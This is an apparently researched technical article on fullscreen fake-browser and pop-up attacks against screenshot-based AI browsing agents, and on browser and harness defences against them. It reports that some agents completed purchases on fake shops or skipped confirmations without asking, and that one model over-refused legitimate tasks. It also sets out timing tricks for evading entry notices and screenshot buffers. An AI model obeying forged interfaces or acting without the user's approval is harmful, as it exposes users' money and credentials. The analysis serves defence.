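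If a page goes fullscreen, the browser enlarges the viewport, so the next page-only screenshot may be a different size. Anthropic advises developers to keep these screenshots at one consistent size, because the model infers the viewport's dimensions from them. A harness that does this by scaling every screenshot would remove the change in size that could reveal the page had gone fullscreen.

The browser use tool can also give the model a text outline of the page's buttons, links and fields. This outline helps little against a browser-in-the-middle attack, in which the page shows the screen of a remote browser, because remote-desktop pictures often have no elements to list. Anthropic expects the model to fall back on screenshots in such cases.

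Even a picture of the whole display can lose important detail, because models limit image size and harnesses shrink pictures from large screens. By Anthropic's figures, a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display shrinks to about five pixels at 1,280 by 720. The letters of an address shrink in proportion. The model can ask for a zoom at full resolution, which works for an address bar because it stays on screen, but an entry notice may fade before the harness takes the second picture.

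### Between two pictures

According to OpenAI's *Computer use*, the harness runs every action in the model's request in order, then captures the screen once. Anthropic's model typically ends a group of actions with a screenshot.

The samples wait only briefly before taking a screenshot. Anthropic's waits half a second after a click to let the application respond. Google's waits for the page to load after each action, then one more second. Chrome's entry notice lasts about 4.5 seconds, so a harness that takes a screenshot of the whole display half a second after a click should capture it.

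Several actions in one request can use up that time. If the agent pauses for one second after each action, a click that starts fullscreen followed by four more actions would delay the screenshot until at least five seconds after the click. Google's sample wouldn't capture the notice anyway, but a developer might use the same timing with screenshots of the whole desktop.

A hostile page can also delay its fullscreen request, because a click counts as a user activation for a few seconds. Suppose an agent clicks a play button and the harness takes a screenshot half a second later. The page waits two seconds, goes fullscreen and draws a fake browser. Chrome's notice disappears about 6.5 seconds after the click. If the next screenshot comes later than that, neither screenshot contains the notice, even though both cover the whole display. Anthropic warns developers that computer use may be too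 slow compared with a person using the computer, so a gap this long is plausible.

Developers can narrow the gap. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate a computer by writing short programs, which can contain loops and conditions. Such a program could take a screenshot every second for several seconds after a click and return them all. But the developer or the model would have to think of doing this, and each extra screenshot takes up room in the model's input.

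### How long a picture stays in the model's input

The model works from the input it receives with each request. Its context window limits the size of that input and is measured in tokens, the small units into which models divide text and images. According to Anthropic, a screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. Because instructions and other text also use tokens, a 200,000-token window can fill up in well under 100 screenshots.

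Anthropic suggests keeping the three latest screenshots and replacing older ones with short placeholders in batches of 25. Batching saves money because unchanged input costs less to process again. The number of screenshots in the model's input rises to 28, then drops to three. Anthropic warns that anything outside this buffer of screenshots is gone, but its sample code replaces only the images, so the model would still have its own remarks and a list of its clicks.

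The sample code also keeps the first screenshot, although Anthropic's description says the oldest are removed first. When there are 29 screenshots, the code removes the 25 just before the last three. This looks accidental, but it is useful because the first screenshot may be the only one that shows the machine's real desktop before a hostile site could draw a copy of it.

Anthropic advises developers not to remove pictures in the harness when using Claude Opus 5.5 or its other newest models, because removing a picture invalidates the reasoning the model produced after it. Developers can have Anthropic's servers clear old results instead. If they remove a picture anyway, the task can continue, but without that reasoning.

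Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes clearing as a way to remove stale or irrelevant material, such as old tool results. An hour-old screenshot of the browser is stale for the task, but the model would need it to notice that the window now looks different.

For tasks longer than about 50 actions, Anthropic also recommends having a model replace the conversation with a summary. The agent then continues with the summary and a few recent screenshots. In Anthropic's sample instructions, the summary includes the pages visited and, optionally, the current address and domain. If a fake browser is on the screen when the model writes the summary, the model may record the address the attacker drew as fact. The screenshot showing that address may disappear soon afterwards, leaving nothing to check it against.

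OpenAI tells developers to keep the model's requests and their results in the conversation, but doesn't specify how many screenshots to keep. One of its samples stops after 20 responses and Google's stops after five turns, so both should finish with every screenshot still available. Longer tasks would eventually fill the context window.

An agent that writes programs can keep screenshots outside the model's input. In OpenAI's set-up, variables persist from one program to the next, and screenshots can stay in the computer's memory. A program could then compare the current screen with an old one pixel by pixel, even after the old one has left the model's input.

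### Held keys and addresses in text

Some agents can't hold Escape for the roughly two seconds it takes to leave a page with a keyboard lock. The computer tool that OpenAI documents has nine actions, including a key press and a wait, but none that holds a key. An agent that writes programs can hold a key with PyAutoGUI or Playwright, which have separate functions for pressing and releasing it.

| Tool | What the picture covers | Holding a key | Current address as text |
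|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, computer use | Whole display | Up to 300 seconds | No |
| Anthropic, browser use | Page only | Up to 30 seconds | Yes, if the harness reports it |
| OpenAI, computer tool | Page or desktop, as the developer chooses | No such action | Not in the samples |
| OpenAI, programs written by the model | Whatever the program captures | Yes, through the library | If the program reads it |
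| Google, computer use | Page only, in the sample | A command for key combinations; developers can add others | Yes, with every result |

Anthropic's computer use tool can also repeat a key up to 100 times in one action, which should be fast enough to trigger Firefox's warning about the keyboard lock. The agent would see the warning only if the harness captured the screen while the warning was showing.

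Models receive page addresses in different ways. With Anthropic's browser use tool, the harness reports the open tabs, and Anthropic's service adds their titles and addresses to the text of a result. The service adds nothing to zooms or to screenshots without text, and it doesn't repeat unchanged information. The model may therefore be looking at a new screenshot when the last address it received is several results back. Google's sample sends the address with each screenshot. OpenAI's separate toolset for browsers also lets the harness report each tab's title and address.

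Anthropic's computer use tool can return the cursor's position as text, but none of its 17 actions reports the site's address, so the model has to read it from the screenshot. Anthropic suggests sending information such as the time or the state of the display with each screenshot, and a developer could include the address there.

### Four meanings of "no memory"

A screenshot agent with no persistent memory may lack any of four things, and each needs a different remedy.

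Unless the harness supplies notes, the agent may not remember that a site deceived it in an earlier session. The browser, however, may still be as the last session left it, because OpenAI treats the conversation and the computer as separate, and restoring one doesn't restore the other.

A screenshot-reading agent may have lost older screenshots from the current session, because some harnesses prune or summarize earlier input to stay within the model's limit. On a short task, a developer can avoid this by keeping the full history.

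A screenshot-reading agent can't see the screen between screenshots. It can fill this gap only by taking screenshots more often or getting a report from the browser itself, not by keeping more of the screenshots it takes.

Finally, the agent may not know what its particular machine normally looks like. Someone who uses the same laptop every day knows its theme, its bookmarks and which programs are usually open, and could use these details to spot a fake like Feross Aboukhadijeh's. A model may recognise a Linux desktop in general without knowing this one. A fresh virtual machine is also easier to imitate, because it has no personal bookmarks and probably uses the standard theme.

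A developer can supply some of this knowledge in advance. For repeatable tasks, Anthropic recommends including example screenshots in the model's instructions. These are meant to help the agent complete the task, but they would also show it what the genuine window looks like. A written description can help too. Google's sample instructions for a phone begin by stating that the model is operating an Android device, so a Windows taskbar would look out of place.

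These gaps differ between agents. One agent's harness keeps every screenshot, starting with the ordinary desktop, while another agent starts when a page is already fullscreen, perhaps because an earlier session left the browser that way.

| What may be missing | Every screenshot kept | First screenshot already fullscreen |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier sessions | Still missing | Still missing |
| Older pictures from this session | Supplied | There are none |
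| The time between pictures | Still missing | Still missing |
| The machine's usual look | Partly supplied by the early pictures | Still missing |

A model that keeps every screenshot can compare the current one with earlier ones, so it could notice that the theme or the tabs had changed. The faked exit from a fullscreen film could still deceive it, just as it could deceive a person who remembered the whole session.

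An agent that starts in fullscreen hasn't lost any screenshots, so more storage wouldn't help it. It needs an example of the machine's normal appearance, or information that doesn't come from the page.

An agent that has seen the real window can also lose that advantage during a task. If the harness keeps only the three latest screenshots and all three show the fake window, the model has little more information than an agent that started with the fake window. Its earlier remarks about the real window may still be in the text, if it wrote any.

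### Missing a change and having nothing to compare

Change blindness in people is a different problem from losing the earlier screenshot. The visitor who clicked Aboukhadijeh's link had seen the real browser a moment earlier and could have noticed the difference. A model that no longer has the earlier screenshot can't compare the two, however good it is at spotting changes. If it has both, it can still miss the difference, and the remedy is better attention to those screenshots rather than more storage.

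Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action has worked without checking the result, and suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after each step and state whether the step succeeded. This should catch a click that missed its target, but it is less useful against a faked exit, which looks like the expected result.

Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that scan screenshots for attempts to manipulate the model. Anthropic says they look for deceptive interface elements, among other things, but are one layer of defence and not a complete solution. They mainly target commands hidden in web content, and a fake login page may contain no commands, only the form that the agent expected to find.

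The performance results in Anthropic's guide cover click accuracy and task success, including scores on the OSWorld Verified benchmark, but not how often a model notices that the browser's interface has changed. A model could do well on both measures and still miss a replaced address bar, because ordinary tasks rarely require it to look for one.

A direct test would give a model pairs of screenshots from the same session, some showing two genuine windows and others in which a page had replaced the second window with a copy. The test would count the copies that the model reported without a hint and the genuine windows that it wrongly called fake. Repeating the test without the first screenshot would show how much of the model's success came from comparing the two screenshots and how much from noticing flaws in the copy.

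## Which browser mitigations still work for such an agent

Until someone runs such a test, the best way to judge a browser's safeguards is to work out what each one requires of the user. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that browsers require a click before sensitive operations, ask before a site uses the camera, and show the site's address. These safeguards all rely on the user performing each action and seeing each page. A screenshot agent performs the actions, but it sees only what its harness captures, at the moments of capture.

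### The required click

WHATWG's *User interaction*, the part of the HTML standard that defines user activation, limits each activation to a short time so that the user has a chance to connect the click with what the page does next. The click rule therefore relies on a user who meant to click and is still watching a moment later.

The browser can't check either of these things. It marks each input event as trusted or untrusted, and only trusted events create an activation. According to the documentation of Puppeteer, a library for controlling a browser from a program, all the input events it generates are trusted. An agent's click can therefore open fullscreen just as a person's can. Browser makers rely on trusted input from software in their own tests. Searchfox's *Test for click activation trigger* has software click on a page, then checks that the page has an activation to use up. The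 test collection that browser makers share has a function that simulates an activation, which web-platform-tests' *testdriver.js Automation* describes as a way to test operations that require user interaction. According to Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 14072*, Philip Jägenstedt used it to automate a fullscreen test.

Automation software can also create a user activation when nobody has clicked. Mozilla's developers added an option that makes Firefox treat a script run by automation software as a user gesture (jgraham, *Add support for "userActivation" parameter to script evaluation*). Deno's *Runtime.CallFunctionOnParameterType.userGesture* documents a similar option in a debugging interface. A harness that turned on such an option for a script that only reads the page would still give the page an activation.

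The rule still has some value for an agent. A page that the agent only looks at can't take over the screen, and a sensible agent clicks only on what its task requires. (An agent that scrolls with the Page Down key has pressed a key, though, and that counts.)

Attackers can often predict what a task will require. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a type of agent designed to resist hidden instructions. One model writes the whole plan without seeing the screen, and a second model looks at the screen and answers the plan's questions, such as where a button is. Attackers can't add steps to that plan, but nearly every browsing task involves a cookie banner, so the researchers hid fake cookie pop-ups in adverts, which sent the agent to attacker-controlled sites. Getting an agent to trigger fullscreen is easier, because a click on anything is enough.

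Under WHATWG's rules, a click inside an embedded frame counts as user activation for that frame and for every page that contains it. If a hostile site embeds a real cookie banner or video player from another company, the agent's click on it lets the hostile site request fullscreen.

For a harness that captures only the page, the click rule hardly matters, because a fake browser can fill the picture without fullscreen.

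### The entry notice

Browsers show the entry notice for a few seconds and then rely on the user to remember it. The notice can help an agent only if a screenshot captures it and that screenshot is in the model's input when the fake window appears.

Suppose the notice lasts 3 seconds and the harness takes a screenshot of the whole display every 5 seconds, at times unrelated to when the page goes fullscreen. A screenshot catches the notice if the page went fullscreen in the 3 seconds before it, so the probability is 3/5, or 0.6. In general, the probability is the notice's duration divided by the gap between screenshots, with a maximum of 1.

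Chrome's notice lasts up to 4.5 seconds. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes a tool that captures the whole desktop but returns only one screenshot, at the end of each batch of actions. A batch can include up to 20 seconds of waiting, during which the tool captures nothing.

| Notice on screen | Gap between screenshots | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds (assumed) | 5 seconds (assumed) | 60% |
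| 3.8 seconds (Chrome, before the fade) | 5 seconds (assumed) | 76% |
| 4.5 seconds (Chrome, with the fade) | 5 seconds (assumed) | 90% |
| 4.5 seconds (Chrome, with the fade) | 20 seconds (longest documented wait) | 22.5% |

If the harness captures only the page, the chance is zero in every row.

The timing of the screenshot and the fullscreen notice is related, because most harnesses take a screenshot soon after a click. If the page goes fullscreen immediately on that click, a screenshot taken 2 seconds later would always include the 3-second notice.

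A dishonest page can wait until after that first screenshot to request fullscreen. The page can't detect the screenshot, but an attacker can estimate its timing from a harness's sample code. With the half-second delay in Anthropic's sample, the page could request fullscreen 0.6 seconds after the click, and Chrome's notice would be gone by 5.1 seconds. A later request would leave the notice on screen until later, making it more likely to appear in the next screenshot. The agent is certain to capture the notice only if its screenshots are never more than about 4.5 seconds apart, including the time the model takes to decide what to do next.

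Even if a screenshot shows the notice, the page can wait until the model no longer has that screenshot. An agent that keeps the three latest screenshots drops the one showing the notice when the third screenshot after it arrives. At one screenshot every 5 seconds, the page has to wait only 15 seconds before it draws a fake window.

Anthropic's suggested method removes old screenshots in batches of 25, which makes it harder for a page to predict how long it must wait for one to disappear. A screenshot is removed after 3 to 27 later ones (15 on average), depending on its place in the batch. At five seconds per screenshot, the longest wait is only 135 seconds. The page can also time the wait without a clock by counting the agent's clicks and key presses, which it receives in fullscreen. Waiting is far less useful to the page if the harness keeps every screenshot or clears them much later.

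The fullscreen notice could still help a model that writes "this site has gone fullscreen" when it sees the notice, because that text could remain long after the image is gone. Chrome's notice now includes the site's domain, so the model could also record which site controls the screen. A model also processes the whole image, while a person waiting for a film to start may never look at the top of the screen.

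But the notice is a small part of the screenshot, and the model has to mention it in what it writes. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), a notification banner of 380 by 90 pixels changed 1.1% of the pixels on an Ubuntu desktop, while a dialog in the centre changed 8.9%. Software that compares two screenshots can easily detect either one, because an idle desktop changes less than 0.05% of its pixels in a second. A model looking for a play button, however, may not mention the banner.

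### Escape

One press of Escape normally ends fullscreen, even if no one saw the notice. But someone has to press it, and people do that when something looks wrong.

Few people would press Escape before typing every password, but a developer can tell an agent to do so even when nothing looks suspicious.

Pressing Escape can still mislead the agent, because the key may only close a menu or dialog and leave the page in fullscreen. Users can still exit by continuing to press it, according to Chromium's fullscreen FAQ. A person notices that the page still fills the screen and presses again. An agent may receive one screenshot in which the menu has closed and the page's fake address bar looks normal, and conclude that it is in an ordinary window.

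Routinely pressing Escape can also disrupt the agent's work, by closing a form it was filling in or stopping a slide show that the task requires to be in fullscreen.

Whether Escape ends fullscreen may also depend on how the harness sends the key. The browser handles the exit, so a key press that reaches only the page isn't enough, even if it arrives as a trusted event. Keys sent through the operating system take the same route as a person's, but a developer who sends them through an automation library should test whether Escape ends fullscreen.

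An agent whose screenshots show only the page learns very little from pressing the key that exits fullscreen. If the fake browser is in an ordinary window, there is no fullscreen to exit, and the fake stays on the screen. If the page was in fullscreen, the real address bar returns, but the screenshot doesn't include it.

### Holding Escape

To leave a page that has locked the keyboard, the user has to hold down the exit key for up to about two seconds. Browsers rely on the user knowing this and being able to do it.

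Some agents' tools can't hold down a key, but a developer can fix that. Making sure the model knows to hold Escape is harder. The instruction appears in the entry notice, which the agent may have missed, or in the warning that Firefox shows after several quick presses. Chrome has required a long press since 2018, so a model may have learned about it in training, but Safari and Firefox introduced their versions only in the spring of 2026. If a model doesn't know about the long press and sees no change after pressing Escape once, it could easily conclude that the page wasn't in fullscreen.

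### Permission prompts

The main browsers no longer prompt before a page goes fullscreen, but they do before it uses the camera, microphone or location, and Google has tested a prompt for keyboard lock. The browser draws these prompts so that a page can't give itself permission. They work if the person who answers is the one whose camera or location is at stake and knows which site is requesting access.

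An agent that works from screenshots of the whole desktop can see the browser's permission prompts and click "Allow". The page can't answer a prompt itself, but it can trick the agent into doing so. A fake prompt drawn by the page is dangerous even to a cautious agent, because clicking its "Block" button gives the page the user activation it needs to go fullscreen.

If the screenshots show only the page, the model never sees a real permission prompt, and the prompt goes unanswered unless the developer has arranged a response. The task may then get stuck, but this is safe because the browser doesn't grant a permission that nobody has approved. Approving permissions in advance to keep tasks from getting stuck removes this protection.

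The harness could pass the decision to a person, but that works only if the person gets enough information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, which asked the user to confirm before it clicked. The confirmation message didn't identify the element or include the reason for the click. Users couldn't tell a legitimate click from one the attacker had caused, so the attack succeeded.

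The agent also has to recognise when a decision needs a person's approval. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) found that attackers could get agents to misjudge a risky action as harmless and skip the confirmation. Iqbal describes how researchers asked the agent in Comet, the browser from the AI company Perplexity, to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, the agent filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking. It did so even though the shop was an ordinary web page that did not use fullscreen to hide the address bar.

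### Safeguards that need nobody to watch

The automatic exits from fullscreen and the permission requirement for embedded frames work the same way whether a person, an agent or nobody is looking at the screen.

An attacker who avoids the automatic exits by drawing everything inside one page has to imitate every site the victim might visit. That may not take much work if the victim is an agent with a fixed task. If the attacker knows the agent is there to sign in to a particular service, one convincing login page is enough.

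### Experiments with fake dialogs and pop-ups

No published experiment appears to have tested a screenshot agent against a page that goes fullscreen. Demonstrations of the attack target people, from Feross Aboukhadijeh's fake bank in 2012 to *The Game of Phishing* (2015), whose fake desktop and browser look like crayon drawings so that nobody could mistake them for a working attack. The closest evidence on agents comes from tests in which an attacker draws a dialog, a pop-up or an overlay.

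*MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a fake desktop. Its October 2026 results cover nine models on 209 desktop cases built from 42 ordinary tasks. In each case, one of the screenshots contained a forged system dialog that asked for something outside the task, such as a destructive command. The attack succeeded if the model chose to click the malicious button.

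| Model | Clicked the malicious button | Same test, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.12% | 66.99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.68% | 65.07% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.58% | 37.32% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 14.35% | 35.89% |

The original instructions for some tasks told the agent to deal with dialogs on its own, which could have encouraged it to trust the fake ones. The neutral instructions removed encouragement to trust urgent or official-looking messages and told the model to treat what it saw as evidence, not as orders. With these instructions, the first three models did only a little better, and Llama did worse.

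Counting only clicks also made some models look safer than they were. A model could accept the dialog's demand and then miss the button, or abandon its real task without clicking. Including these cases raised the figure for Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 42.58% to 78.95%.

Across all nine models, the average success rate was 63.69% for desktop dialogs and 43.00% for forged elements on web pages. This matters for fullscreen because a fullscreen page can draw a complete desktop with a system dialog on it, while a page in an ordinary window can only draw the dialog inside the page. The desktop and web tests used different tasks and different fakes, so the gap doesn't prove that the desktop setting made the models easier to fool. The researchers edited the screenshots directly and didn't carry out the clicks, so there was no browser that could have shown a notice or responded to Escape.

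Tests with web pop-ups have found similar weaknesses, though results vary between models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (June 2026) tested agents in online shops with misleading interfaces. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's violation rate on pop-ups was 62% with one set of instructions and 41% with another, and it reached 100% with the first set when the pop-ups were personalised. GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups well but consistently failed to detect when a shop redirected it to a different domain.

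GPT-5.1's result is the more worrying one for fullscreen. A fake browser works by hiding the real domain, but an agent that doesn't notice a change of domain in an ordinary online shop was already getting little protection from seeing the domain. Keeping the address bar in the screenshot may not be enough for such an agent.

*When Bots Take the Bait* (January 2026) tested deceptive pop-ups on copies of real websites, showing the pop-up at the point where the agent would otherwise have finished its task. The attacks succeeded less often than on simpler test pages, but only because the agents had trouble using the more complicated sites. The attack succeeded in more than 70% of the runs in which the agent either fell for the pop-up or refused it.

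Most such studies deliberately leave the browser's interface alone. In *SecureWebArena* (October 2025), the attacker's pop-ups imitate system notifications, but the rules bar the attacker from accessing the address bar or the browser's settings. A fullscreen page can cover the real address bar without accessing it, and the rules don't address this.

Jones and colleagues at Microsoft showed that transparent or misleading overlays could also make OpenAI's Operator click on something other than what it intended. They attribute this partly to the agent's reliance on still images, since the screen can change after the agent has chosen its action. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) reports on seven attacks against five phone agents that used models including GPT-4V and GPT-4o. All five agents were vulnerable to at least six of the attacks. One attack covers the screen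 with text at 2% to 5% opacity, which people can't see under normal conditions but models can read in a screenshot. A person supervising an agent by watching its screen therefore may not see everything the model sees.

Newer models do better in some tests. In *Conartist* (2026), StepJack, an existing method that spreads hidden instructions over several steps, succeeded in 3.47% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 1.74% against Claude Haiku 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was so cautious that it completed only 41.67% of its legitimate tasks overall, and none under the most explicit attacks. An agent that was that cautious about every fullscreen page would also refuse ordinary films and slide shows.

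We probably can't infer much about a fake browser from these low figures. StepJack is meant to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for, and *Conartist* found that models tend to block steps that don't fit the task. A fake login page does fit the task if the user has asked the agent to log in. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found a similar pattern in defences for an agent that used Qwen3-VL-8B. They worked better against pop-ups that gave explicit instructions than against the benchmark's own attack pages. The pop-up test used 234 pages, with one screenshot for each, and counted an attack as successful if the agent's first click landed on a download button and the defence didn't block it.

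Fullscreen could also be less effective than the dialogs in these tests. A real fullscreen attack needs a click, may leave a notice in a screenshot and has to imitate a whole desktop instead of one box. The experiments show that many models trust interfaces drawn by an attacker, but not how often a fullscreen imitation would succeed.

The verdicts below therefore rest on how the browsers and harnesses work, and not on measured success rates.

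| Mitigation | What it needs from the user | Page-only screenshots | Whole-desktop screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required click | A deliberate click, and attention to what follows | Irrelevant, because the fake needs no fullscreen | Weak; it stops only pages that get no click or key press |
| Entry notice | Attention for a few seconds, then memory | Fails | Partly works, if a screenshot catches it and the model keeps or notes it |
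| One press of Escape | A reason to press it, and a view of the result | Fails as a check | Works if the agent presses it and the page hasn't locked the keyboard |
| Holding Escape | Knowledge of the long press, and a way to do it | Fails as a check | Works if the tool can hold keys and the model knows to do it |
| Permission prompt | A person who knows which site is asking | Usually safe, because nobody answers | Weak, because the deceived model may answer |
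| Automatic exit from fullscreen | Nothing | Works, but the fake needs no fullscreen | Works, but a page can draw fakes that don't trigger it |
| Permission for embedded frames | Nothing from the user, but an honest embedding site | Works, but a frame can still draw a fake inside its own area | Works against frames, but not against a hostile site |

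## Checks that do not rely on what the page draws

Most browser safeguards work poorly for a screenshot agent because they depend on what the agent sees and when. But the developer who runs the agent also controls its browser, and can change the browser's settings, read its state directly and limit what the agent may do on each site. None of these measures requires the model to recognise a fake browser interface.

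### Turning fullscreen off

The simplest measure is to stop anything from going fullscreen. If an administrator turns off Edge's `FullscreenAllowed` policy, users, apps and extensions can't enter fullscreen, according to Microsoft's *Allow full screen mode*. Chromium's code lists a policy of the same name for Chrome on Windows, Linux and ChromeOS, but not macOS. Edge supports its version only on Windows. Microsoft's description doesn't mention ordinary web pages, so a developer should open a test page and confirm that the browser also refuses the page's own request.

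Turning the policy off in Edge also stops anyone from starting the browser in kiosk mode from the command line, so an operator who uses kiosk mode to fit more of each page into a screenshot would have to give that up.

A policy that blocks fullscreen has little effect on most agents. Videos still play inside the page, and an agent that books travel or fills in forms doesn't need a larger picture. Games, slide shows and remote-desktop sites lose more, including keyboard lock, which works only in page fullscreen. Edge can apply the policy per profile, so an operator could keep a second profile for the few sites that need fullscreen.

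A narrower option is to allow fullscreen but refuse keyboard lock, so that one press of Escape still ends fullscreen. Firefox has a preference for this. In Chrome, an operator could refuse it in advance with a site setting, but only in versions that have the permission prompt Xu announced.

A developer who copies a company's standard Chrome settings to an agent's machine should also check for Automatic Fullscreen, which lets listed sites enter fullscreen without the usual click. ChromeOS's *using the fullscreen api without gestures* calls this policy `AutomaticFullscreenAllowedForUrls`. The list should be empty.

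Refusing fullscreen keeps the real address bar on the screen, but a page can still draw a second browser window inside its own area. If the harness captures only the page, refusing fullscreen makes no difference, because the screenshot leaves out the real address bar either way.

### Reading the browser's state

If fullscreen has to stay available, the harness can check for it after each action. A script in the outermost page can read `document.fullscreenElement`, which is empty when no element is fullscreen. This also detects a fullscreen video inside a frame, because the browser marks the frame as fullscreen too. The property stays empty in F11 fullscreen and kiosk mode, so the harness should check the window as well. Chrome's debugging interface, which automation libraries use to control the browser, reports whether a window is normal, minimised, maximised or fullscreen, and gives the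 address of each tab.

These answers are not equally reliable, because some of them pass through code that the page controls.

| What the harness reads | Can the page change the answer? |
|---|---|
| `document.fullscreenElement`, from a script that runs among the page's own | Yes, the page can redefine the property so that it is always empty |
| The same property, from an isolated script | No |
| The window's size, as the page reports it | Yes |
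| A `fullscreenchange` event | Yes, a script can send an imitation |
| The window's state, from the browser | No, but it doesn't show who started fullscreen |
| The tab's title | Yes, the site chooses it |
| The tab's address, from the browser | Not the domain, but the site chooses what follows it |

An isolated script reads the same page but doesn't share the page's changes to built-in functions. Browser extensions normally run scripts this way, and automation libraries can too.

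Once the harness knows that a page is fullscreen, it can force an exit. The standard function for leaving fullscreen removes only the top element, so the harness should call it until no fullscreen elements remain, or tell the browser to restore the window to its normal size. The agent's next click or key press could let the page enter fullscreen again, so one check at the start of a task is not enough. Before the agent types a password, the domain matters more than the window's state, because the keystrokes go to the page at that domain whatever it displays.

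The harness can also pass what it finds to the model with each screenshot. It should send only the domain and a yes or no for fullscreen, because a full address includes text that the site's owner wrote. An attacker could use a path such as `/fullscreen=no/site=yourbank.com` to send the model false information through a channel it has reason to trust.

The same idea can make a person's approval more reliable. Approval requests often describe an action using words from the model or the page, and an attacker can influence both. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a browser that reads the action from the form the agent is about to submit, including the destination domain, the recipient and the amount. It shows these details on a card in the browser's own interface and checks them again just before it acts. In 24 test scenarios, the attacks succeeded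 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks.

Fullscreen would hide an approval card that appears in the browser's interface, so the browser would have to end fullscreen before showing one. A page could draw a fake card, but clicking "approve" on it would only click the page, and the browser would still be waiting for an answer to the real card.

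### Passwords and passkeys

A password manager stores each password with the address of its site and offers to fill it in only at that address, whatever the page looks like. It would not offer a bank password on Feross Aboukhadijeh's fake bank page, because the browser was still on Aboukhadijeh's own site.

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's device or password manager holds the private key, and the site holds the public one. At login, the site sends a random challenge, which the device signs with the private key. The browser lets only the site that created the passkey, or a related address, request a signature, and it includes the page's true origin in the data that the device signs. If a fake bank passed on a signature, the real bank would find the wrong origin in the signed data and reject the login.

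In a browser-in-the-middle attack, the victim's browser is on the attacker's site, which displays a remote browser open to the bank's real login page. The victim's password manager checks the address of the attacker's site and offers nothing. But the login page looks right and works, so the victim may assume that the manager is faulty and type the password from memory or copy it out of the manager, and the manager can't prevent either.

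Passkeys give better protection because the victim has nothing to type. The bank requests the passkey from the remote browser, which doesn't have it. The bank may let the victim scan a code with a phone instead, but a Bluetooth check requires the phone to be near the computer running the remote browser. If the bank also accepts a password or a code sent by text message, though, the victim can choose that option on the real page and sign the attacker in.

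SquareX's example also suggests that a victim who keeps working in the remote browser might sign in to a password manager there. Each site's address would be correct, so the manager would fill in the passwords on the attacker's computer.

An agent with a password in its instructions can enter it on any page, as can a person who types a password from memory. Google's own browser agent avoids this. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), the model has no direct access to stored passwords, and Chrome needs the user's confirmation before it signs in through Google Password Manager. Other developers could have the harness keep the password and type it only when the browser reports the right domain, so that the model can request a login without learning the password.

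This protection doesn't cover card numbers and home addresses, because shoppers need them on many sites. The Comet agent could therefore fill in a saved card at a fake Walmart shop.

### Comparing the screen before each action

An agent can also do harm without typing a secret, for example by clicking a button that sends money. It chooses each click from a screenshot taken several seconds earlier. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* measured this delay for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.51 seconds (range 3.18 to 13.23). In the paper's attacks, a program on the same computer changed the screen one second after the screenshot, so that the agent's click landed on something else.

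The paper's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares it with the first. It crops both images to a 160-by-160-pixel square around the target and calculates their structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. If the score is below 0.92, the harness cancels the click. Ordinary changes, such as a moving cursor, scored above 0.97, while a full-screen overlay scored 0.632. A second test cancels the action if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the square have changed noticeably, and a third looks for new windows with suspicious titles.

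Without the defence, Claude clicked on the fullscreen overlay in 30 of 45 trials, and GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus clicked on it every time. With the defence, none of Claude's clicks reached it. The comparison around the target detected only 30 of the 45 overlays, so the score of 0.632 can't be typical of every trial. In the other 15, the overlay may have resembled the original picture around the target, or the agent may have been typing, which leaves no target to compare. The whole-screen test caught those 15, with 69% of the pixels changed.

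The defence stopped all 180 attacks on Claude that visibly changed the screen. It added less than a tenth of a second to each action and cancelled none in 30 trials without an attack. It failed against a third type of attack, which placed a transparent layer over a shop's "Place Order" button. The screen looked the same, so the defence stopped only one of 45 attempts, and that was because of an unrelated animation.

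The overlays in these trials were ordinary desktop windows opened by a program that was already running on the machine. A web page can't open such windows, and it needs the agent to click before it can go fullscreen. The harness makes its comparison before that click, when nothing has changed yet. If the page goes fullscreen right after the click, the next screenshot shows the fake browser and becomes the new reference. The harness compares the fake with itself, finds no difference and lets the agent continue. The same happens if the fake was already on the screen when the session began.

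The comparison does work against a page that delays going fullscreen. Suppose the page goes fullscreen two seconds after the click, when the harness has already taken its next screenshot and the model is choosing an action. The fresh screenshot taken before that action will look very different, and the harness will cancel the action. The delay can also keep Chrome's entry notice out of the agent's screenshots, so the comparison helps where the notice is least reliable. But if the harness then gives the model the new screenshot and carries on, later comparisons will use the fake screen as the reference. When most of the screen suddenly changes, the harness should instead check the browser's state.

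The whole-screen test may be too sensitive for the web. Its limit of 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels on a 1,920 by 1,080 display, or a square of 64 by 64. In the 30 trials without an attack, less than 0.04% of the pixels changed, but a page with a video or an animated advert would exceed the limit constantly. Raising the limit would weaken the protection.

### Whether the model uses a true signal

Even if the harness gives the model the true address, the model may follow the picture instead. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a screenshot and a text description of the same page's structure, with a label in the text changed so that the two disagreed. On 120 web pages, the models followed the picture in 21% to 59% of cases and the text in the rest. They read 85% to 93% of the labels correctly from the screenshot alone, so they weren't misreading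 the picture. With icons and other controls on phone screens, five of the seven models followed the picture at least 80% of the time.

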